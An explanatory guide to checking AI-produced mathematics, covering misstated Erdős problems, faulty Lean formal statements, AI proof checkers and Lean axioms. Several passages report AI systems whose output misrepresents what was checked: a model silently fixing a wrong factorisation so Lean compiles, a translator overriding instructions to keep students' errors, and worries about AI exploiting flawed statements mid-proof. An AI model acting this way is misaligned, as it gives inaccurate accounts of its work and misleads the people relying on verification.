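Problem 728 is to determine how large the gap a + b − n can be when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!. Without further conditions the answer is trivial. If b = n, the gap is a and both products equal a! × n!, so the gap can be as large as you like. Forbidding b = n doesn't help much, because if b = n − 1, the divisibility still holds whenever a divides n. For example, n = 1,000, b = 999 and a = 500 give a gap of 499.

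Sothanaphan excludes these answers by requiring a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some fixed positive ε. With ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, for example, neither may exceed 900. According to Tao, Erdős had misformulated the problem, and people on Thomas Bloom's site worked out a version in the intended spirit only in the months before the AI proof. Tao thinks this helps explain why the literature contained no solution.

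Kevin Barreto's AI-generated proof of that version is stronger than necessary, because its a and b are both very close to n/2. They satisfy the condition for every ε below one half, so it doesn't matter which value Erdős would have chosen.

Erdős sometimes posed two versions of one problem. In November 2025 the proof tool Aristotle proved a version of problem 124 in Lean by itself. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, asked the Lean community's forum whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who cared about Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was right. Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked a harder version in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and an easier one in two obscure problem collections from 1997. Aristotle had proved the easier one, which Bloom considered about as hard as a competition problem. He speculated that Erdős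 had meant to ask the harder version in the collections too, but miswrote it.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes the same case as a faulty translation into Lean that nobody noticed until the AI found a trivial proof. Bloom's account is more precise, because the Lean code matched a question that Erdős had asked in print.

Problem 401 is ambiguous because Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether "we can find" two numbers with certain properties whose sum is well above n, but didn't specify for which n. A copy of Bloom's page on the site *Open-access mathematical research insights* lists a result for each reading. Barreto and another user proved with ChatGPT that such numbers exist for infinitely many n. Sothanaphan, also with ChatGPT, disproved the claim that they exist for all large n. The counterexamples are values of n one less than a power of a certain prime. Bloom prefers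 the first reading because it fits problems 728 and 729.

Most of the misreadings in DeepMind's run occurred because Feng and colleagues had not given their agent the definitions on Bloom's site, so it often chose another legitimate meaning of a technical term. One such term is "convolution", a way of combining two sequences by multiplying pairs of terms and adding up the products. Additive convolution pairs positions that add up to n, such as 2 and 4 for n = 6, while Dirichlet convolution pairs positions that multiply to n, such as 2 and 3. A result about one need not hold for the other, so it is worth copying a site's definitions into the prompt along with the problem.

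Even an accurately copied problem statement can be wrong. The agent found a correct, nontrivial solution to problem 75 as worded on Bloom's site, and that wording matched a paper by Erdős. Feng and colleagues discovered only after consulting outside experts that Erdős had misstated his own question in that paper.

### Formal statements that are false or trivial

Before Lean can check a proof, somebody has to translate the problem into code, and small slips in the translation are easy to miss. Buzzard's Xena post gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. This code is close to his:

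```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 2 < n → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

∀ means "for all" and ℕ means the natural numbers, so the statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n greater than 2. Many mathematicians start the natural numbers at 1, but Lean starts them at 0. With a = b = c = 0 and n = 3, the equation becomes 0 + 0 = 0, so the statement is false. Adding `0 < a → 0 < b →` before `2 < n` fixes it, because if a and b are positive, c must be positive too.

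Lean compiles the faulty version without an error because `def` only defines a statement and doesn't assert that it is true. No proof of it will compile, but a disproof takes one line, and a chatbot told to "prove or disprove" the statement could return that line as a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A slip can also make a statement too easy to settle. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set, such as an interval that includes its endpoints, reaches a maximum. A faithful version requires the set to contain at least one point, and concludes that the function's value at some point x in the set is at least as large as its value at every other point. Forgetting to exclude the empty set makes the statement false, because the empty set has no x.

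If the author swaps "there is some x" and "for every y", the statement becomes that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as large as it is at y. This is true of any function, because x can equal y. Swapping them is the more dangerous of the two mistakes, because a proof of the trivial statement compiles and may have the real theorem's name.

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a set of guidelines for people who announce proofs, warns that a theorem's name doesn't guarantee what it states. A user can define any complicated statement and call it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Users can also redefine the natural numbers or the operations on them, so that a different statement looks exactly like Fermat's Last Theorem. The guidelines recommend comparing the claim with Mathlib, whose maintainers have checked its statements of several famous theorems and conjectures. If Mathlib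 doesn't state the theorem, the guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim.

### Definitions that nobody has checked

A one-line statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Buzzard's first example is a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem about shapes defined by polynomial equations. Mathlib doesn't yet define some of the objects in the conjecture, so in November 2026 the statement relied on more than 10,000 lines of extra code.

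His other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The theorem gives a complete list of them. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof, whose statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library of Lean code. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from that library. Around 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit into no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked carefully that the sporadic groups' definitions were correct.

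He thinks the strongest evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false, and the system could not have proved it. But if the theorem says only that every finite simple group is on the list, the proof doesn't rule out a faulty definition that adds extra groups to the list, because the theorem would still be true and perhaps easier to prove.

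### Lean code without the main theorem

Correct Lean code can also prove less than its paper claims. About 45 percent of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with some Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 results with code, and in around 38 of them (13 percent) the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company released the collection before it had finished some of the formalisations.

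One of the 38 is a paper that claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which has been open since 1960. The conjecture concerns multiplicity, a number that measures how irregular a shape is near a point. The paper claims the result without the usual restrictions, but the main theorem in the Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers that corollary impressive in itself, though a reader who sees Lean code next to the paper could easily assume that Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

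theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis, a conjecture about describing spaces algebraically, has the same problem. Buzzard adds that for many of the other papers nobody had yet run his tests, though he has no reason to expect them to fail.

### Budden's claim about Navier–Stokes

In late 2025 David Budden, who had once been associated with DeepMind and was promoting a start-up, claimed on social media to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem with Lean. The problem asks whether a smooth fluid flow always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time. On 2 January, Freeman (2026) asked on the Lean community's forum where to follow the discussion, in a thread titled *Budden's claims about Navier Stokes*. The replies soon turned to the formal statement Budden said he was using.

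Budden had not posted a complete proof. Buzzard recalled that Budden's first Lean code didn't compile, and Jason Rute wrote that the only file that compiled was quite incomplete. The formal statement came from a public repository of Lean versions of the Millennium Prize problems, the seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Forum members found this statement badly broken.

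The repository's definition of a solution includes a number T, the time until which the flow lasts, and a domain, the set of points where the equations have to hold. The formal statement offers two alternatives, existence or breakdown:

- Existence requires a solution with T equal to infinity. But T is an ordinary real number, which is never infinite, so no solution can meet the requirement.
- Breakdown requires a solution that nobody can continue to a later time. The definition gives the domain a default value, but users can replace it with the empty set. Every equation then holds automatically, because there are no points at which it could fail. Any solution therefore has a longer "continuation", and breakdown never happens.

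Since both alternatives are false, the statement is easy to disprove. Mirek Olšák did so in a short Lean file, which he jokingly posted as a full solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Tomas Skrivan worried about a less obvious case, in which an AI finds the flaw and uses it in the middle of a long proof that otherwise looks reasonable.

Repairing the alternatives would not have been enough because, as Olšák pointed out, if they were exact opposites, anyone could prove "existence or breakdown" by logic alone, without learning which is true. Skrivan therefore drafted a replacement with existence and breakdown as separate theorems. In his draft, existence assumes no outside force acts on the fluid, while breakdown allows one, so both could be true.

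The official Millennium problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements, and the two about breakdown allow a force. *From Solvers to Research* reports that OpenAI released a proof of breakdown with a force in September 2026 and presented it as a resolution of the problem. Liu doesn't consider it a resolution, because mathematicians expect the version with a force to be much easier and find it less interesting. He also reports a dispute over whether OpenAI's formal statement captures the informal one. The proof may therefore fit the official wording without answering the question that specialists care about most.

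Rute expected the Lean community to examine a claimed solution to a famous problem quickly. He worried more about small theorems that get no such attention. Yaël Dillies, who reviews contributions to DeepMind's library of formal conjectures, admitted in the same discussion to accepting wrong statements the week before.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

Even if the formal statement is right, the Lean proof may not follow the written proof that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain how this happens in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. An AI starts with a formal statement and a written argument, writes Lean code, and revises the code until it compiles. This process doesn't test whether the code still uses the original reasoning. If the written argument contains a mistake, the AI has to depart from it to get the code to compile.

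They give a small example in which a user wanted to prove that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The user's proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 but the product equals −1. When the user asked GPT-6 Astra to turn this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled. A user who looked only at the compiler's output would conclude that the original proof was correct.

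A translation into Lean is most likely to change a proof's meaning where the written proof is wrong. *LeanSide* (2026) is a system that translates students' proofs into Lean step by step. Experts judged that it had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2 percent) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19 percent). One common cause was a small error in the student's step, such as multiplying matrices whose sizes don't match. Lean would not compile such a step, so the system corrected it, although its instructions told it to preserve the student's mistakes.

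Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release. Lemma 8.6 in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation using the first m + 4 derivatives of the input, but the closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5. Both arguments add up infinitely many terms, one for each frequency. The terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency in the paper and like the inverse fourth power in Lean, which requires the extra derivative. Both sums are finite in two dimensions, so the paper's stronger estimate may well be correct, but the Lean code doesn't establish it.

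The other mismatch is in the proof that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between the solutions. The Lean proof uses a bound that also depends on how quickly that difference varies in space, and it reaches its conclusion through different inequalities. Neither bound obviously implies the other.

Neither mismatch casts doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. The mismatches matter to people who want to learn the method from the paper or use one of its lemmas elsewhere. They still need referees to check the written proof as usual. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

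Bastounis and colleagues found it delicate and very time-consuming to compare the two proofs by hand. But when they asked GPT-6 Astra about each suspected passage, it found the relevant Lean code and described the difference in just over three minutes. Readers can do the same with any lemma they intend to rely on, then check the lines the model points to.

The paper also argues on theoretical grounds that no program can always tell whether a faithful translation is possible. Suppose an author defines r as 1/(n + 1), where n is the smallest number for which some equation has no solution, and then remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. If the equation has a solution for every n, then r doesn't exist and the remark is meaningless. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can determine, for every equation, whether r exists. This result is about programs that must work for every equation, so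 it doesn't rule out a faithful translation of a particular paper.

Their illustration uses the equation x + y = n, which always has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no smallest n without a solution. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A Lean version of the remark therefore sets n to 0 and r to 1, and it compiles.

### How to read a formal statement

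AI reviewers can help compare a formal statement with the original, but their record is uneven. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta claimed success on 56 percent of the target statements in one book, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, a Lean user who could not find a single one without a fatal error.

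*M2F* (2026), another project that formalises textbooks and papers, relies on a human expert for the final comparison, because AI reviewers can miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code. The expert found nothing to correct in the test textbooks. AI reviewers also caught some mistakes in *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of research problems. One reviewer compared each of 200 formal statements with its source, and another looked for an easy proof or refutation of it. Of the 200 statements, 22 needed repairs.

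The following steps combine these methods with the advice of Lean users. They assume that you can read basic Lean.

1. Find the theorem that corresponds to the headline claim. Its statement is everything before `:=`. Make sure the code proves it and doesn't merely define it.
2. If Mathlib already states the result, compare the two statements.
3. Look up every name in the statement that isn't from Mathlib, then the names in those definitions, until only Mathlib's remain. Check whether the author has relied on a default value that others can change.
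4. Go through the English sentence one clause at a time and find the code for each object, assumption, quantifier and conclusion. In the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, no code corresponds to the word "positive".
5. Go through the code and look for anything the English doesn't contain, such as an extra assumption or a fixed value where the original allows any value. *AIProver* (2026), whose instructions to its model include both comparisons, warns that this is the half that people skip.
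6. Try extreme cases such as 0, the empty set and infinity. Lean's conventions can be surprising here. For natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0.
7. Derive something you know to be true from the statement, as Petrin (2024), in *Strategies for testing theorem statements are correct*, suggests. A correct version of Fermat's Last Theorem should imply at once that 1ⁿ + 1ⁿ is not 1ⁿ when n is greater than 2.
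8. Ask a model in a new chat to prove or refute the statement in a few lines. If it succeeds with a famous conjecture, the statement is almost certainly wrong.
9. Before announcing a result, ask an experienced Lean user and a specialist in the subject to read the statement. The Lean user is more likely to notice a problem with subtraction, and the specialist is more likely to notice that the theorem isn't the one people wanted.

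## Checking a written proof or an explicit counterexample

Most chatbot answers are in ordinary prose, so a person has to check the mathematics as well as the statement. This can take minutes if the answer is an object that is easy to test, such as a counterexample, but an expert can take months to check a long argument.

### Answers that anyone can test

One example is the Hadamard matrix of order 668 that Levent Alpöge and two colleagues found with Claude's help. In this grid of 1s and −1s, any two of the 668 rows must agree in exactly 334 places. A short program can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in seconds, and whoever runs it doesn't need to know how the matrix was found. Liu notes that the announcement covered all twelve orders below 2,000 for which no Hadamard matrix had been known.

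The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is almost as easy to check. To refute the conjecture, you need a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, and two different points that it sends to the same place. In the form that Tao gives, Alpöge's map sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
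- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y is zero, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first coordinate is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The map sends both of these points, and also (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse.

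To calculate the determinant, you work out how fast each of the three output coordinates changes as x, y or z varies, and put the nine rates in a 3 × 3 grid. At the origin the rows are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so the determinant is −2. It has to be −2 at every other point too. The determinant is a polynomial in x, y and z of degree up to 18, which can have 1,330 coefficients, and all of them except the constant term have to be zero. A computer algebra program can multiply everything out and confirm this, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives short Mathematica code for the check.

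Within a day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had checked the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. Their work, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, is in the Archive of Formal Proofs, an online collection of Isabelle proofs. They defined polynomials as expressions, gave rules for differentiating them, and proved that these rules produce the usual partial derivatives. Their theorem that the determinant is −2 therefore doesn't rely on a computer algebra program. AI helped them write the proofs, but Isabelle checked every step.

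Ramos and colleagues also showed that multiplying the first coordinate by −1/2 makes the determinant exactly 1, which refutes the version of the conjecture that requires this value. They obtained a counterexample in every dimension above three by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. They make no claim about two dimensions.

None of these checks explains why the conjecture fails. Tao's explanation starts with the fact that a cubic polynomial can have several factorisations into a linear and a quadratic one. For example, x³ − x equals x(x² − 1), (x − 1)(x² + x) and (x + 1)(x² − x). You can't tell from the product alone which pair it came from, but you can recover the pair exactly if you also know roughly what it was. Multiplication can therefore be undone near any suitable pair but not overall, as a counterexample requires. Tao then restricts the pairs to a three-dimensional set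 that polynomials can turn into ordinary space. He says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why this last step works.

A proof of the two-dimensional case would be much harder to check than the counterexample. In 2004 a mathematician spent about a hundred hours checking every detail of Carolyn Dean's proof of that case and announced that it was correct. According to the Wikipedia discussion page *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*, the planned lectures on the proof never took place, and Dean was later trying to repair a flaw.

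### How experts read a long proof

A reader should first check that the whole argument is available. On 20 November 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without an outside force. Part of the proof is numerical, and Liu reports that they had not yet released that part, so other mathematicians could not check the whole proof.

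The next task is to find the key step. Much of a long proof is usually standard material, but if specialists have tried the problem and failed, the proof should contain something they had not tried. In the proof of problem 1196, the new part was the rule for choosing the next divisor. If every step looks familiar, the problem may have had little attention. If specialists have worked on it, one of those steps is probably wrong.

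Experts test such a step on small cases. Suppose a proof about distances in the plane relies on a lemma that no point can have more than six others at distance exactly 1 from it. Seven points on a circle of radius 1 refute this. The lemma is true if all the points are at least 1 apart, a condition the author left out. But small cases can't prove a lemma. Fermat's formula 2^(2^n) + 1 gives primes for n = 0 to 4 but not for n = 5.

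It also helps to ask what else the argument would prove. The Jacobian conjecture is now known to be false in three dimensions, so anyone who announces a proof in two dimensions should be able to point to a step that fails in three. If every step also works in three dimensions, at least one is wrong, and a reader can know this without finding the mistake.

For some famous problems, specialists know of obstacles that any proof has to get past. In 1936 Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn described a function that has the same kind of symmetry as the Riemann zeta function but has zeros off the line where the Riemann hypothesis places those of the zeta function. A proof of the hypothesis that uses only the symmetry would apply to their function too, so it must be wrong. A correct proof needs a property that their function lacks, such as being expressible as a product over the primes.

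Proofs by mathematicians are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede point out in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. To tell whether a mistake makes a proof fail, the reader has to work out what depends on the faulty line and whether a weaker version of it would be enough.

Someone without specialist training can, for example, ask a chatbot where the proof uses each assumption, then ask for a counterexample to the theorem with that assumption removed. If the theorem needs an assumption that the proof never uses, the proof contains an error.

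### The unit distance conjecture

OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture is the most thoroughly checked of the famous AI results written in ordinary prose. The conjecture proposed an upper limit on how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid with spacing 1 has nearly 2n such pairs, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1.

You can give most points more neighbours at distance 1 by shrinking a larger grid. On a grid of whole numbers, 16 different steps have a squared length of 65, such as 1 across and 8 up, or 4 across and 7 up. If you shrink the grid so that these steps have length 1, every point far enough from the edge has 16 neighbours at distance 1.

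The number of steps depends on the prime factors of the squared length. Eight steps have squared length 5, 16 have squared length 5 × 13, and 32 have squared length 5 × 13 × 17. Each new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of steps. But these primes keep getting larger, so the grid has to grow faster and faster to fit the steps in. The number of neighbours therefore grows without limit, but more slowly than any fixed power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, the number of pairs is below n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

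OpenAI's model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory, which Liu describes as using number fields and a Golod–Shafarevich argument. A number field is an extended number system. In the ones used here, each number takes many ordinary coordinates to describe, compared with two in the grid. In a suitable field, one small prime splits into many factors, and each factor can do the job of a new prime in the grid. The number of unit steps can therefore grow exponentially with the number of coordinates without using larger primes.

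The number of points grows exponentially too. Suppose, with invented figures, that a field of size d gives n = 1,000^d points, each with 2^d neighbours at distance 1. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, each point has about n^0.1 neighbours however large d is, and the number of pairs is about n^1.1. This works only if there are larger and larger fields in which the figure of 1,000 doesn't grow. A theorem that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1964 makes it possible to find such fields.

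Unlike the Jacobian counterexample, which can be checked by computing a single case, this one needs a proof that the construction works for arbitrarily large n. The conjecture is about all sufficiently large n, so no single set of points contradicts it.

The companion paper's nine authors verified and explained the argument. A reader's comment on Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) quotes a description of their version as "human-digested, somewhat simplified, and somewhat generalized". Such a version is better evidence that a proof is correct than a referee's approval, because it is hard to simplify and generalise a proof without understanding why each step is there. Later work with related techniques provided another opportunity to find any errors.

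Further evidence came days after OpenAI's announcement, when Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof.

Quanta Magazine reports that Tim Gowers, who would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, later observed that the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans". That probably made the proof easier to check, because the reviewers could rely on published theorems and focus on how the model had combined them.

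### The three manuscripts withdrawn in October

OpenAI's October release was much harder to review because it had 722 manuscripts, about half of them unverified when they came out. OpenAI posted them on 6 October and withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

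A wrong sign can ruin a proof because many arguments depend on two large terms cancelling. If one sign is wrong, the terms add instead, and the estimate that relied on the cancellation fails.

The three withdrawn manuscripts are about 0.4 percent of the total, but that is a poor estimate of the share that contained mistakes. Within days OpenAI had also revised fourteen others. Liu reports that his checking program OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions of all eleven survived revision. These preprints were not a random sample, but they suggest that a paper can stay online with a real error and still have a correct main theorem.

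Some results in the release have been examined much more closely. One is the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which the zeros of the zeta function stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. Human experts have worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

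The withdrawn papers also show why the source of a proof's lemmas matters. If a chatbot's proof relies on a recent manuscript, you should check whether that manuscript has been withdrawn or found to be wrong before announcing the result.

### AI models as proof checkers

Liu gives the most useful figures on how often AI checkers catch mistakes. The tests used proofs that people had already judged correct or wrong, taken from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, a benchmark called Hard2Verify, and the twenty problems in the first two rounds of First Proof. OSVerify's developers ran it on weak models to imitate checking proofs of problems that a model can't reliably solve.

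The table shows the share of wrong proofs that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5 percent of the correct ones. A zero means the method could stay within this limit only by accepting every proof. All figures are for gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download.

| Method | Putnam (58 wrong, 50 correct) | Hard2Verify (163 wrong, 37 correct) | First Proof (59 wrong, 35 correct) |
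|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict from the model | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote among 16 verdicts | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with a specially trained judge | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The problems in the First Proof column are the closest to open problems. OSVerify rejected 58 percent of the wrong proofs there and passed the other 42 percent. If it also passed 95 percent of the correct ones, its approval would multiply the odds that a proof is correct by 0.95/0.42, or about 2.3. A 1 percent chance that a proof is correct would rise to only about 2 percent. On the Putnam problems, the version with the trained judge would multiply the odds by about 9.

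These figures come from the developers of one of the methods, and stronger models should do better. But strong models also miss mistakes, as they did in the draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture.

A checker can also object to correct proofs. Another method, pseudo-formalization, could not reject any wrong proofs in Hard2Verify without also rejecting correct ones. When OSVerify's judging agent reviewed pseudo-formalization's objections one by one, together they rejected 92.6 percent of the wrong proofs and none of the correct ones. The test had only 37 correct proofs, so the true rate of rejecting correct proofs could still be several percent.

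Models can also reject a true claim because their training data is out of date. A couple of days after Alpöge's post, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before somebody found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Claude replied that nobody had found one. Because a model asked whether a conjecture is true may answer from memory, it is better to give it the formulas and ask it to compute the determinant. Tao used a chatbot this way to confirm several of his own calculations.

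### Masullo's manuscript

AI checkers had a prominent test in November 2026, on a human-written proof. Alessandro Masullo had worked for 12 years on a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a large family of similar functions. His draft, *The Music of the Primes*, is 940 pages long. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading it for months and giving Masullo extensive feedback.

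On 20 November, hours after Alpöge announced his own proof, Conrad's colleague Ravi Vakil posted the draft. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), he wrote that the proof was done without AI and was looking good so far. He had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the writing, and then to show the proof to enough people before announcing it. Instead, he asked readers to check it quickly, formalise it and fill any small gaps.

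About eight hours later Vakil added an update, which Torres quotes: "several people have contacted me to report problems in the proposed proof". They had found the problems with the help of different AI models.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 outlines Masullo's argument in *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026). The argument builds on formulas that equate a sum over the primes with a sum over the zeros. In 1998 Alain Connes obtained such a formula for finitely many primes at a time. Masullo splits the calculation up by prime and argues that all but finitely many primes contribute nothing, which would extend Connes's formula to all primes.

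In the unusual final step, Masullo measures the size of functions so coarsely that only zeros inside a narrow vertical strip affect the result. He then makes the strip arbitrarily narrow and concludes that no zeros lie to the right of the line where the hypothesis places them. The symmetry of the functions rules out zeros on the left.

A reader with limited time could start with the step that changes the measure, since earlier work used much finer measures in which every zero counts. The reader would have to check that the formula still holds under the new measure, and that zeros outside the strip are absent and not just undetected by it. The reader could also ask where the argument uses a property of the zeta function that the Davenport–Heilbronn function lacks.

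Conrad was one reader helping to improve a draft, while Vakil's post put it in front of many people at once, and they chose which of their models' objections to send him. Comparing their eight hours with Conrad's months is therefore not a fair test of AI against an expert. A model's objection can also be mistaken.

Vakil said the reported problems would have to be resolved before the proof could gain acceptance, according to IANS (2026). Conrad described the manuscript as "undergoing major revision", according to Number 10's blog post *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts can't judge whether the method works until the revision is finished.

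## Checking a proof written in Lean

Once the formal statement matches the problem, three of the four questions in Kevin Buzzard's Xena post of 12 November 2026 remain: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel. Software does nearly all of this, but somebody has to run the right tools in the right order.

### Does the code compile?

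To compile a Lean project, you run `lake build` in its folder. Lean turns each proof into an expression that spells out every logical step, and the kernel checks that expression. In a code editor, two blue check marks appear next to a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof.

It is safest to compile the file in a sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from the rest of the computer. Lean is a general programming language, so compiling a file can run any command its author put there, including one that deletes your files. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that a determined attacker's code can compromise your system during the build, and no later check on that system could then be trusted.

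A short Lean file takes only minutes to check. In the Xena Project's *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, Buzzard recounts that on 11 July 2026 a correspondent told him OpenAI's model Sol had answered a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's by finding a counterexample. In an ordinary group of four operations, repeating any one of them four times returns you to where you started. The counterexample was a group scheme (roughly, a group described by polynomial equations) of order 4 without this property. Buzzard, who had once spent a week on the question, refused to read the 12-page AI-generated write-up and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later.

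Buzzard skimmed the 1,076 lines to make sure that they contained only theorems and nothing that could harm his laptop. He then confirmed in less than five minutes that the statement used only concepts from Mathlib, that it asserted that a counterexample exists, and that the proof compiled.

Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, and Claude produced it in 11 days. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the code, he put it in a sandbox on his own machine, which quickly ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the code compiled.

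A correct proof can fail to build because Lean changes from one release to the next. *The Footprint Moved*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI agents, describes a test of 26 Lean files from the site's pages. Two no longer compiled under the latest release, Lean 4.36.0, but small repairs fixed both without changing any statement. Only one of the site's 25 sets of instructions had named the Lean release to use, so if a build fails, it helps to ask the author which release they used.

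A successful build rules out gaps in the theorem's own proof and errors from bugs in the programs that write parts of proofs. The proof could still rely on a lemma with a gap in another file, an added axiom or a deliberate trick.

### Does it prove the theorem as stated?

A theorem can compile without a warning even though it depends on an unfinished one. Here is an example:

```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
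theorem headline : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper
#print axioms headline
```

Lean warns about the `sorry` in `helper` but not about `headline`, whose proof correctly cites `helper`. In a large project the two could be in different files. The last line makes Lean list every axiom that `headline` depends on, directly or through other theorems. The output is `sorryAx`, the axiom that Lean uses for a missing proof.

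Most serious theorems depend on some or all of Lean's three standard axioms, which are harmless:

- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` makes objects equal once you have decided to ignore the differences between them, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction.
- `Classical.choice` picks a member of any collection that has one, even if there is no rule for picking it.

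Any other name in the list needs an explanation. An author can declare any claim as an axiom, including the theorem itself, and the kernel will accept a proof that cites it. Jason Rute wrote on the Lean community's forum that he wouldn't rule out axioms completely, since an author might use one for an important earlier result that is too hard to formalise. But he thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

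An author can also put an unproved result into the theorem as an assumption. Such an assumption doesn't appear in the list of axioms, but anyone who reads the theorem's statement can see it. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence formalised OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture with one such assumption, a theorem of number theory that takes more than 100 pages to prove. A month later Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a formal proof without the assumption. Sol had written the proof's 1.2 million lines in three weeks.

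The list of axioms can also change between Lean releases. Artificial Wasteland gives a one-line theorem about even numbers that depends on two of the standard axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and on all three under 4.36.0, because the newer release proves an auxiliary fact differently. The theorem's meaning is the same, and a change like this matters only to someone who has promised to avoid a particular axiom.

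### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Proofs that use native evaluation also have an extra axiom. Normally the kernel works through a calculation step by step according to Lean's logic. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the calculation into machine code and runs it, and the kernel accepts the result without checking it. This is much faster, but the proof's correctness depends on the compiler and on any separate fast code supplied for individual functions.

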